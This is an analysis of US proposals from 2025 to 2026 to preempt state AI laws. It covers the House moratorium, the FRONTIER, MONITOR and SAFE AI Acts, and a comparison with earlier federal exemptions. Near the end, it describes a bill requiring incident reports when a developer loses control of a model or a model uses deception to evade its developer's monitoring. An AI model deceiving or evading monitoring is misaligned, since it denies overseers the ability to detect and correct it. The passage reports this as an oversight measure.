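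Even a narrow reading of the ban did not resolve Bullock's larger concern, which was about laws that states had not yet written. The ban would have covered 2027 to 2029, when more capable models might create risks that no legislature had considered in 2026. Trahan's office presented the three-year limit as a way to force Congress to return to the subject. If Congress let the ban lapse, states could legislate again, but only after a three-year delay.

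### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the draft and introduced the safety portion as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The new version barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas, and only for catastrophic risk: public disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It left states their power over child safety, privacy and general consumer protection. Colorado's law would have survived, since it deals with ordinary decisions about people and not with catastrophic risk. But the narrower preemption had no expiration date.

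The duties increased with a company's size. Size was measured over the previous three years.

| Developer of a frontier model | Main federal duties |
|---|---|
| Any | Report on each new model and on serious safety incidents |
| Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI | Also publish a safety framework, register, and undergo a yearly audit |
| Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI | Also hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continuously |

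The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill's text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding of danger. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison.

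The same section also protected companies by barring any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could therefore no longer improvise export controls on that ground, as critics said it had done with Fable 5.

The narrower preemption won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, endorsed the July bill, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. Nat Purser of the AI auditing group AVERI, who had also had concerns about the draft, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. A coalition led by ARI, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, wanted more. In a September letter to Senate leaders, it asked for binding government standards and federal minimums that states could exceed (ARI, 2026).

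### California's law under two texts

The table applies the House moratorium of 2025 and the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 to the main parts of California's SB 53 to show how much the two approaches differ.

| Part of SB 53 | House moratorium, May 2025 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Blocked, with no replacement | Blocked, with a federal version for large developers |
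| Report on each new model | Blocked, with no replacement | Blocked, with a federal version |
| Incident reports to the state | Blocked, with no replacement | Blocked, but state attorneys general could ask to receive the federal reports |
| Whistleblower protection | Unclear, because it regulates employers as much as AI | Stands |
| Plans for a public computing center | Stands, because it promotes AI | Stands |

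The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says that the July clause was aimed at California's SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. The clause itself is less clear, because it forbids "new" obligations and California's were already in force. A company and the state could have ended up in court over the meaning of "new".

The July bill could also have left some frontier developers with no duty to produce a safety framework. California requires one from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, however much they spend on AI. A frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on developing AI over three years would have fallen below the bill's $1 billion spending threshold, so it would not have needed a federal framework. California could not have required one either, because the bill barred states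 from imposing disclosure duties on any AI developer, including those below the threshold. The company would still have had to publish a federal report on each new model.

New York and Illinois would have lost their 72-hour deadlines and the power to tighten their rules later. In exchange, the federal bill offered audits that California lacks and an emergency power that no state has. State attorneys general could also have enforced the federal rules by suing for the same penalties.

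### Competing drafts in the fall

By September 17, 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared House committees but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch," Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had his own safety bill. Senators did not expect any of them to move soon, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

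Like the June and July texts, a Senate draft reported that month would have overridden state law in exchange for federal rules, but its federal rules were stronger. It would have legally required developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, known as a duty of care, and let the government block dangerous models. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Whether such a bargain favors safety depends largely on enforcement, because states could not step in if a federal agency never used its power to block models.

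In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The company has long called for regulation of frontier AI, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model.

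### The position in December 2026

Three bills now lead the debate, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
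|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and Republican Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff working inside the companies |
| Control over release | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before any release | Government safety standards, with power to block models that fail |
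| Liability | Not a main feature | Not a main feature | Developers liable for harm to others from a model's unintended actions |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require minimum human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They consider it the strongest of the three, but note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long time at the current pace of AI development.

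The change on state law reduced Republican support. Obernolte co-led the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which preempted state rules, but has not signed on to the revised one. Trahan says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor and is still a discussion draft. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so supporters of preemption could still demand it in exchange for their votes.

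Like the supplement and driverless-car bills, any of these that has not passed by early January will lapse. The president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has already given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, a requirement that the FRONTIER Act would have written into law.

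## How the AI proposals compare with the earlier exemptions

Most of the AI proposals since 2025 reuse a mechanism from an earlier exemption, such as a block on state rules, a fixed end date or a case-by-case waiver. The table compares the two groups, and its last column shows how long the earlier exemptions lasted before Congress largely undid them and how long the AI proposals would last before lapsing.

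| | What it blocks | Who keeps authority | Do lawsuits survive? | Who bears the harm, and did they agree? | What firms must report | Sunset and renewals | Years to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplements, 1994 | FDA approval before sale | FDA after sale; states | Yes | Users, who choose the product | Serious adverse events, since 2006 | None | 9½ for ephedra; the exemption remains |
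| Online platforms, 1996 | Most suits over users' posts | Federal prosecutors | Mostly no | People whom posts harm; no | Nothing | None | 22 for sex trafficking; the rest remains |
| Internet taxes, 1998 | State taxes on access | Congress | Not relevant | State budgets; no injuries | Nothing | 3 years; eight extensions, then permanent | Not reversed |
| Derivatives, 2000 | Federal rules on most swaps; state gambling laws | Bank supervisors | Fraud claims | Taxpayers and the wider economy; no | Nothing on most swaps | None | 9½ |
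| Spaceflight, 2004 | Most FAA rules for people on board | FAA, for public safety | Passengers waive most claims | Passengers, in writing; crew | Hazards and safety record, to passengers | 8 years; eight extensions | None in 22 |
| National banks' mortgages, 2004 | State lending laws | OCC | Contract and tort claims | Borrowers, who signed | Records, to bank examiners | None | 7½ |
| Fracking, 2005 | Federal injection permits, except for diesel | States; EPA in emergencies | Yes | Neighbors; no | Nothing under the drinking-water law | None | None in 21 |
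| Approved medical devices, 2008 ruling | State rules and suits that add to FDA requirements | FDA | Only if the maker broke FDA rules | Patients, on a doctor's advice | Injuries and malfunctions | None | Not reversed |
| Hobby drones, 2012 | FAA rules on model aircraft | FAA, against dangerous fliers | Yes | Bystanders and other aircraft; no | Flights near airports | None | Under 7 |
| Medical software, 2016 | FDA device rules | FDA, over some of it | Yes | Patients, who rarely choose it | Nothing to the FDA | None | None in 10 |
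| Driverless-car waivers | Some equipment standards | NHTSA; states | Yes | Riders, by choice; other road users, no | Crashes, and more under each waiver's terms | 2 to 3 years, renewable | 2 to 3, if not renewed |
| **AI:** House moratorium, 2025 | Most state AI laws | Federal agencies; states through general and criminal law | General claims | Users, and outsiders who never agreed | Nothing | 10 years | 10, if not renewed |
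| SANDBOX Act, 2025 | Federal rules a company asks to lift | White House office and agencies; states | Not its subject | Same | Risks, in the application | 2 years, up to 10 in total | 2 to 10 |
| White House framework, 2026 | State rules on AI development | States over fraud, children and their own AI use | Not over misuse by others | Same | Little | None | No limit |
| June 2026 draft | State laws specific to model development | Commerce Department; state attorneys general; states over use | Yes, except against auditors | Same | Safety frameworks, new models, incidents | 3 years | 3, if not renewed |
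| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New state duties on disclosure, audits and incidents | Same, with more left to states | Mostly yes | Same | Same | None | No limit |
| Three bills of December 2026 | No stronger state laws | Commerce Department; states | Yes; one adds claims | Same | Varies; all require evaluations | Not needed | Not relevant |

Congress took between about 7 and 9½ years to largely reverse each of three earlier exemptions, for hobby drones, derivatives and national banks' mortgages. The ten-year AI moratorium would have outlasted all three. These three are not a typical sample, though, because some of the other exemptions, such as the internet tax ban, may never have needed reversing.

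Reporting requirements seem to affect how quickly anyone notices a mistake. Metabolife could keep thousands of health complaints about ephedra to itself, and before 2010 no regulator had complete data on who owed what on swaps. The House moratorium would have blocked state reporting requirements without creating federal ones. The June 2026 draft would have applied California's reporting deadlines nationwide.

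### The 2025 moratorium and its two models

In legal form, the 2025 moratorium was closer to the internet tax ban, as its supporters argued. The spaceflight moratorium restrains a federal agency and does not affect state law.

The AI moratorium would have blocked laws that had little to do with taxes. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the liberal Center for American Progress, notes that the 1998 tax ban covered one well-defined activity. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, reviewed state laws individually and judged that the moratorium would probably void an Illinois law against discriminatory hiring software and a Utah law requiring businesses to disclose some uses of AI. It might also have voided part of a Texas privacy law that barely mentions AI, because the law lets people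 opt out of automated profiling. The 1998 act also let states with existing access taxes keep them, at least for a time, whereas the moratorium would have suspended AI laws already in force.

The moratorium would have been looser on safety than the spaceflight pause. The FAA can still protect bystanders, and it regains some power over passenger safety after an injury or a near miss. The AI moratorium would not have restored any state power after an accident. If an AI system had caused a disaster in the second year, states could not have passed a law aimed at AI until the tenth year, unless Congress stepped in.

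The derivatives law of 2000 is probably a better comparison than either. Like the AI moratorium, it overrode state law without putting a federal rule in its place, and people who had never bought a swap eventually paid for AIG's losses. The moratorium was milder in one respect, because it left federal agencies free to use any powers they already had.

The moratorium also raised a constitutional question. According to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless federal law also regulates private conduct there. States would therefore have had a serious argument against the moratorium, though a court might still have upheld it, since the internet tax ban has stood for 28 years without an accompanying federal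 tax scheme.

### Where the 2026 proposals belong

Unlike the internet tax ban and the spaceflight pause, the June 2026 draft would have imposed federal duties on AI developers, so it has more in common with the nutrition labeling law. In the late 1980s many states were considering their own labeling rules, and food manufacturers asked Congress to override them. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that the first Bush administration came to support overriding the state rules once legislators had written tough federal rules that states could enforce but not change.

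The draft offered a similar trade. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal duties. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, explains that this was meant to keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure." AIG's federal supervisor, which did not understand the company's swaps, is an example of such a failure.

The draft still resembled the internet tax ban on two subjects, training data and watermarking, where it would have blocked some state requirements without replacing them with equivalent ones. California requires developers of any size to publish a summary of their training data, and the draft would have ended that duty for companies below the frontier. The state also requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. The draft would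 have replaced part of that law with voluntary standards.

The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 was closer to the federal ceiling on car safety, which displaces state rules only where a federal standard exists. The Act's emergency power resembled the imminent-hazard power over supplements. According to Rep. Trahan's office, a company subject to an order could have demanded a quick hearing at which the Commerce Secretary had the burden of proof. The Secretary would have had better information than the FDA had on ephedra, because an outside verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had to refer it within 72 hours. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

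The White House framework of March 2026 is the AI proposal most like Section 230, because it would have protected developers indefinitely from state penalties for what other people did with their models. *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, describes the approach as light-touch. Cruz's SANDBOX Act would create a waiver system like NHTSA's, but with no general cap on how many people a product can reach, and it would let the White House overrule the expert agency.

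The Senate draft of September 2026 would have combined preemption with a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This is roughly the arrangement for high-risk medical devices, whose makers need FDA approval but are exempt from most state requirements. Senator Blackburn's bill also combined preemption with a duty of care, but the duty was to prevent "foreseeable harm to users," according to the National Law Review. Read literally, that excludes people harmed by someone else's use of AI.

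The three December bills are not exemptions. The MONITOR Act would in fact introduce for AI the premarket approval that supplements avoided in 1994.

### The argument that state rules conflict

The case for preemption starts with the cost of complying with many state laws at once. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, reports in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, in 40 states. Even Haykel, who works for a group that opposed the moratorium, accepts that a single national rule would spare small firms compliance costs and legal uncertainty. California's training-data law, for example, applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as to large companies.

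But the number of laws is a poor measure of how often they conflict. Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at the 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024. Twenty-two states had banned AI-generated child abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, and seventeen had restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Sixteen had set up bodies to study AI, and fifteen had funded research. A company can obey all of these laws at once. Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded in September 2025 that the feared chaos had not arrived.

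California, New York and Illinois have since regulated frontier models, which makes the argument somewhat stronger. But their laws overlap heavily, and a developer could satisfy most of them by meeting the shortest deadline and hiring an auditor. The history of car emissions rules suggests how many different standards an industry might accept. Manufacturers came to accept two, California's and a national one, but lobbied for federal rules once New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own.

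Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado's 2024 act would reduce the state's employment by 40,000 jobs and its output by $7 billion. The law had not taken effect when the projection was made, and the legislature replaced it in 2026. The episode gives some support to both sides, because Colorado passed a law that even its governor had doubts about, and then the state itself changed it.

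### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035, with $561 billion coming from extra tax receipts and $39 billion from cheaper contracts. This estimate is the most prominent number in the debate.

For the tax receipts, CCIA took a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI would raise US economic output by 1.5 percent by 2035. It phased the gain in over ten years and multiplied it by 17.3 percent, the average share of output that the federal government collects. For 2035 the sum is:

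1.5% × $43.9 trillion ≈ $659 billion, and 17.3% × $659 billion ≈ $114 billion.

The arithmetic is correct, but it credits preemption with the whole benefit of AI, which would make sense only if AI added nothing to the economy wherever states could regulate it. CCIA claims only that adoption "would likely slow significantly" without preemption. If state laws held back a tenth of the gain, preemption would add about $56 billion in tax receipts, and if they held back a hundredth, it would add under $6 billion. The Penn Wharton forecast dates from September 2025, when states were already passing AI laws, so it may describe the economy without preemption.

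CCIA calls its figure conservative because it used the lowest of four forecasts of AI's benefits. That choice doesn't address the main uncertainty, which is the share of the benefit that depends on preemption, and CCIA offers no evidence on that share.

CCIA's estimate of contract savings rests on a more modest assumption, that uniform rules would raise the use of AI by 20 percent at firms that sell professional services to the government. CCIA combines this with a figure from its own research, that AI makes workers 15 percent more productive, to get a 3 percent saving on $1.3 trillion of contracts.

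Another estimate by CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, put the total at up to $269 billion, with $65 billion from contracts and up to $204 billion from taxes. The two totals differ by a factor of more than two, and the contract figures differ in the opposite direction, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the inputs. Neither estimate subtracts anything for harm that state laws might have prevented.

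### National markets, the early internet and foreign rivals

The strongest of the four premises is that AI models cross state lines. Training a model costs a great deal, serving one more customer costs little, and the same model goes to every state, so one state's rule on training affects the whole country. Fu and Phillips-Robins, who reject a general ban on state AI laws, agree that national rules make the most sense for model development.

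The national-market argument supports a narrower exemption than some advocates want. A landlord's screening software or a hospital's sepsis alert is used in one place, and states already regulate landlords and hospitals. The argument also supports adopting a single national rule, which the 2025 moratorium did not contain.

Advocates also worry that one large or eager state could set policy for everyone, but Congress can respond when that happens. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food, and less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a weaker national standard that overrode it. Advocates can fairly answer that Congress has argued over AI since May 2025 without passing anything, so a company facing a bad state law could not count on Congress to override it quickly.

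The comparison with the internet is less convincing. The industry grew enormously under Section 230 and the tax ban, and Lerner's work on copyright suggests that investors care about legal risk. But the growth began before either law, and GAO found no clear effect of access taxes on broadband adoption. Parker Rogers's work on medical devices better supports the idea that lighter rules bring more invention, though the devices that became safer were made by companies that faced lawsuits. AI companies have also built and sold the current generation of models while states were free to regulate them, and in its own paper CCIA calls the tools of 2025 "vastly improved" over those of 2022.

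The last premise is that foreign rivals, especially China, will not wait. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter from a coalition of advocacy groups, calls regulatory fragmentation a threat to national security and asks for a temporary block while Congress writes a lasting framework. Speed matters more for AI than for most technologies because a lead in AI models may bring a military advantage.

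The premise justifies preemption, though, only if state laws slow American developers enough to matter. The frontier laws mostly require documents, reports and, in Illinois, an audit, which cost little compared with training a frontier model. Federal export controls caused the most visible delay of 2026, the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5. Some safety rules might even help American developers against rivals. The June draft, for example, required a company's framework to cover how it protects its model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Advocates of the derivatives law made a similar argument about competition from London, and American taxpayers still paid for AIG's losses.

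### The case against preemption

Critics' main objection to the 2025 moratorium was that it offered no federal substitute for state law. Past practice largely supports them. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement, though the derivatives law is one of the exceptions covered here. The evidence on national banks' mortgages suggests that a weak federal substitute may not be enough either.

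One reply to this objection is that AI was never unregulated. Will Rinehart argued in testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee that lawmakers should look first to existing legal systems and that badly designed state laws are the greater risk. He favored narrow preemption with pilot programs and sandboxes. The objection has also been much weaker since June 2026, because the later House bills contained federal duties. The remaining question is how good the federal regulation would be. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would have run the system under the June draft, has a budget of about $15 million a year. The draft authorized a larger sum, but Congress would still have had to appropriate it.

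Critics also expect any temporary block to become permanent. Only two of the earlier exemptions in the table had an expiration date in the statute, and Congress extended each eight times. Congress also followed its brief 1998 pause on derivatives rules with an exclusion in 2000 that had no end date.

That is a small sample, and a sunset may work better when the federal duties outlast the preemption, as they apparently would have under the June draft. After three years, developers would have faced both federal rules and new state rules, which would have given them a reason to bargain. Under the spaceflight moratorium, companies gain from every extension and have nothing to offer in return.

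Good evidence supports the argument that states find problems first. California limited car emissions before Congress did, North Carolina restricted predatory mortgages in 1999, and California's regulators stopped Cruise's driverless cars within weeks of the dragging accident. The federal AI bills borrow from California, New York and Illinois. State legislators from both parties also oppose preemption. S&P Global (2025) quotes the leaders of the National Conference of State Legislatures, a Democrat from Illinois and a Republican from Montana, calling for "partnership, not preemption."

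States can find some problems more easily than others. A state civil rights office can learn from complaints that a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants. It is much less likely to discover that a model could help build a biological weapon, because finding that out takes security clearances and scarce technical staff. Learning from the first accident is also a poor method when that accident could kill thousands of people. These are reasons for federal rules on catastrophic risk, and they support the July bill much more than the moratorium.

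A compromise would let states apply for permission to set stricter rules, as California can for car emissions. Hung (2026) discusses conditional preemption, in which the federal government sets baselines and waivers allow some flexibility. The supplement preemption bill contains a similar system, but its usefulness would depend on the FDA's willingness to approve requests in time.

The remaining objection is that AI can harm people who haven't consented to the risk. Passengers on New Shepard sign a form listing the dangers. A job applicant usually doesn't choose the software that screens the application, and the Economic Policy Institute's *How a ban on enforcing state AI regulation harms worker power* warned that the moratorium would make discrimination by such software easier. Victims of a cyberattack or a pandemic would have had even less say. The best reply is that third parties also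 benefit from AI, for instance through new medicines, and nobody asks their consent before a rule delays those benefits. The cap on driverless cars involves the same trade-off. That trade-off justifies weighing harms against benefits, but it doesn't justify leaving people who are harmed without a remedy.

### How AI differs from every precedent

AI changes much faster than the technologies in the earlier cases. Alvarez points out that there were no large language models ten years before the moratorium debate. A ten-year block would therefore have covered products that nobody could describe when Congress voted. Rapid change also weakens the case for detailed rules, which may be out of date before they take effect. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary halt dangerous models almost immediately. This power partly makes up for the Act's 18-month delay.

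Fixed thresholds also become outdated. The July bill let the regulator raise its computing threshold by rule, but the sponsor's summary includes no power to lower it, so a dangerous model trained with less computing power might have fallen outside the bill. The best way to keep up with the technology is probably to have any preemption expire after a short period and to give an agency the power to revise its rules quickly.

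The possible harm is also much larger. The July bill defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people, or cause at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Among the precedents, only derivatives caused larger losses, and those were financial. This weighs against any exemption that, like the spaceflight moratorium, prevents the regulator from acting until someone is injured.

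It also makes a track record hard to interpret. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe were the same every year, and that ten years passed without one. The record would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a yearly risk of up to 26 percent:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.26.

If the risk of a catastrophe were 1 percent a year, a ten-year moratorium would have about a 90 percent chance of passing without one, and supporters could then cite it as a success. Evidence about the risk would have to come from engineering tests and near misses rather than accident counts. The scale of a catastrophe is also a reason not to rely on the states alone, because the harm would extend beyond the state with the weakest law.

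Very few companies build the most advanced models, and Stan's account of the Senate talks names only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Supervision should therefore be cheap. The FDA cannot visit most supplement facilities in a given year, but a federal AI office could keep staff at every frontier company. The small number of companies also weakens the claim that these duties would crush start-ups. But a handful of rich companies can lobby more easily than thousands of small ones, and a regulator may come to depend on them for expertise.

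Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic revealed that their models had found weaknesses in encryption, and that the National Security Agency urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography standards. Congress had no comparable warning before it exempted hobby drones or swaps. This evidence of danger makes it harder to argue that regulators should wait to learn more about AI, though supporters of light rules can argue that the companies came forward without a statute forcing them to.

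Companies can also leave out of voluntary disclosures whatever they find inconvenient to admit. *The FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, would have required reports when outsiders stole a model's weights, when a developer lost control of a model, or when a model used deception to get around its developer's monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The last category would have covered near misses, which the FAA's count of catastrophic spaceflight failures leaves out.

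Much existing law applies to AI. People can sue under common law, states can enforce general laws on fraud and discrimination, and AI companies probably lack the immunity that online platforms had. This favors narrow preemption, since a bill that blocks only a few state duties leaves much of this law in place. The June and July texts did so, but the White House framework would have removed more, because it protected developers whose models others misuse.

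Lawsuits are a weaker safeguard against catastrophe than against ordinary injury. A plaintiff may be unable to show that a model, rather than a library or a search engine, gave an attacker the crucial help. The damages could also exceed everything a company owns, a problem Rogers also saw with small device makers. Required insurance could cover some of the shortfall. Commercial rocket operators must insure against claims by outsiders, but neither the 2025 moratorium nor the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 included a similar duty for AI developers.
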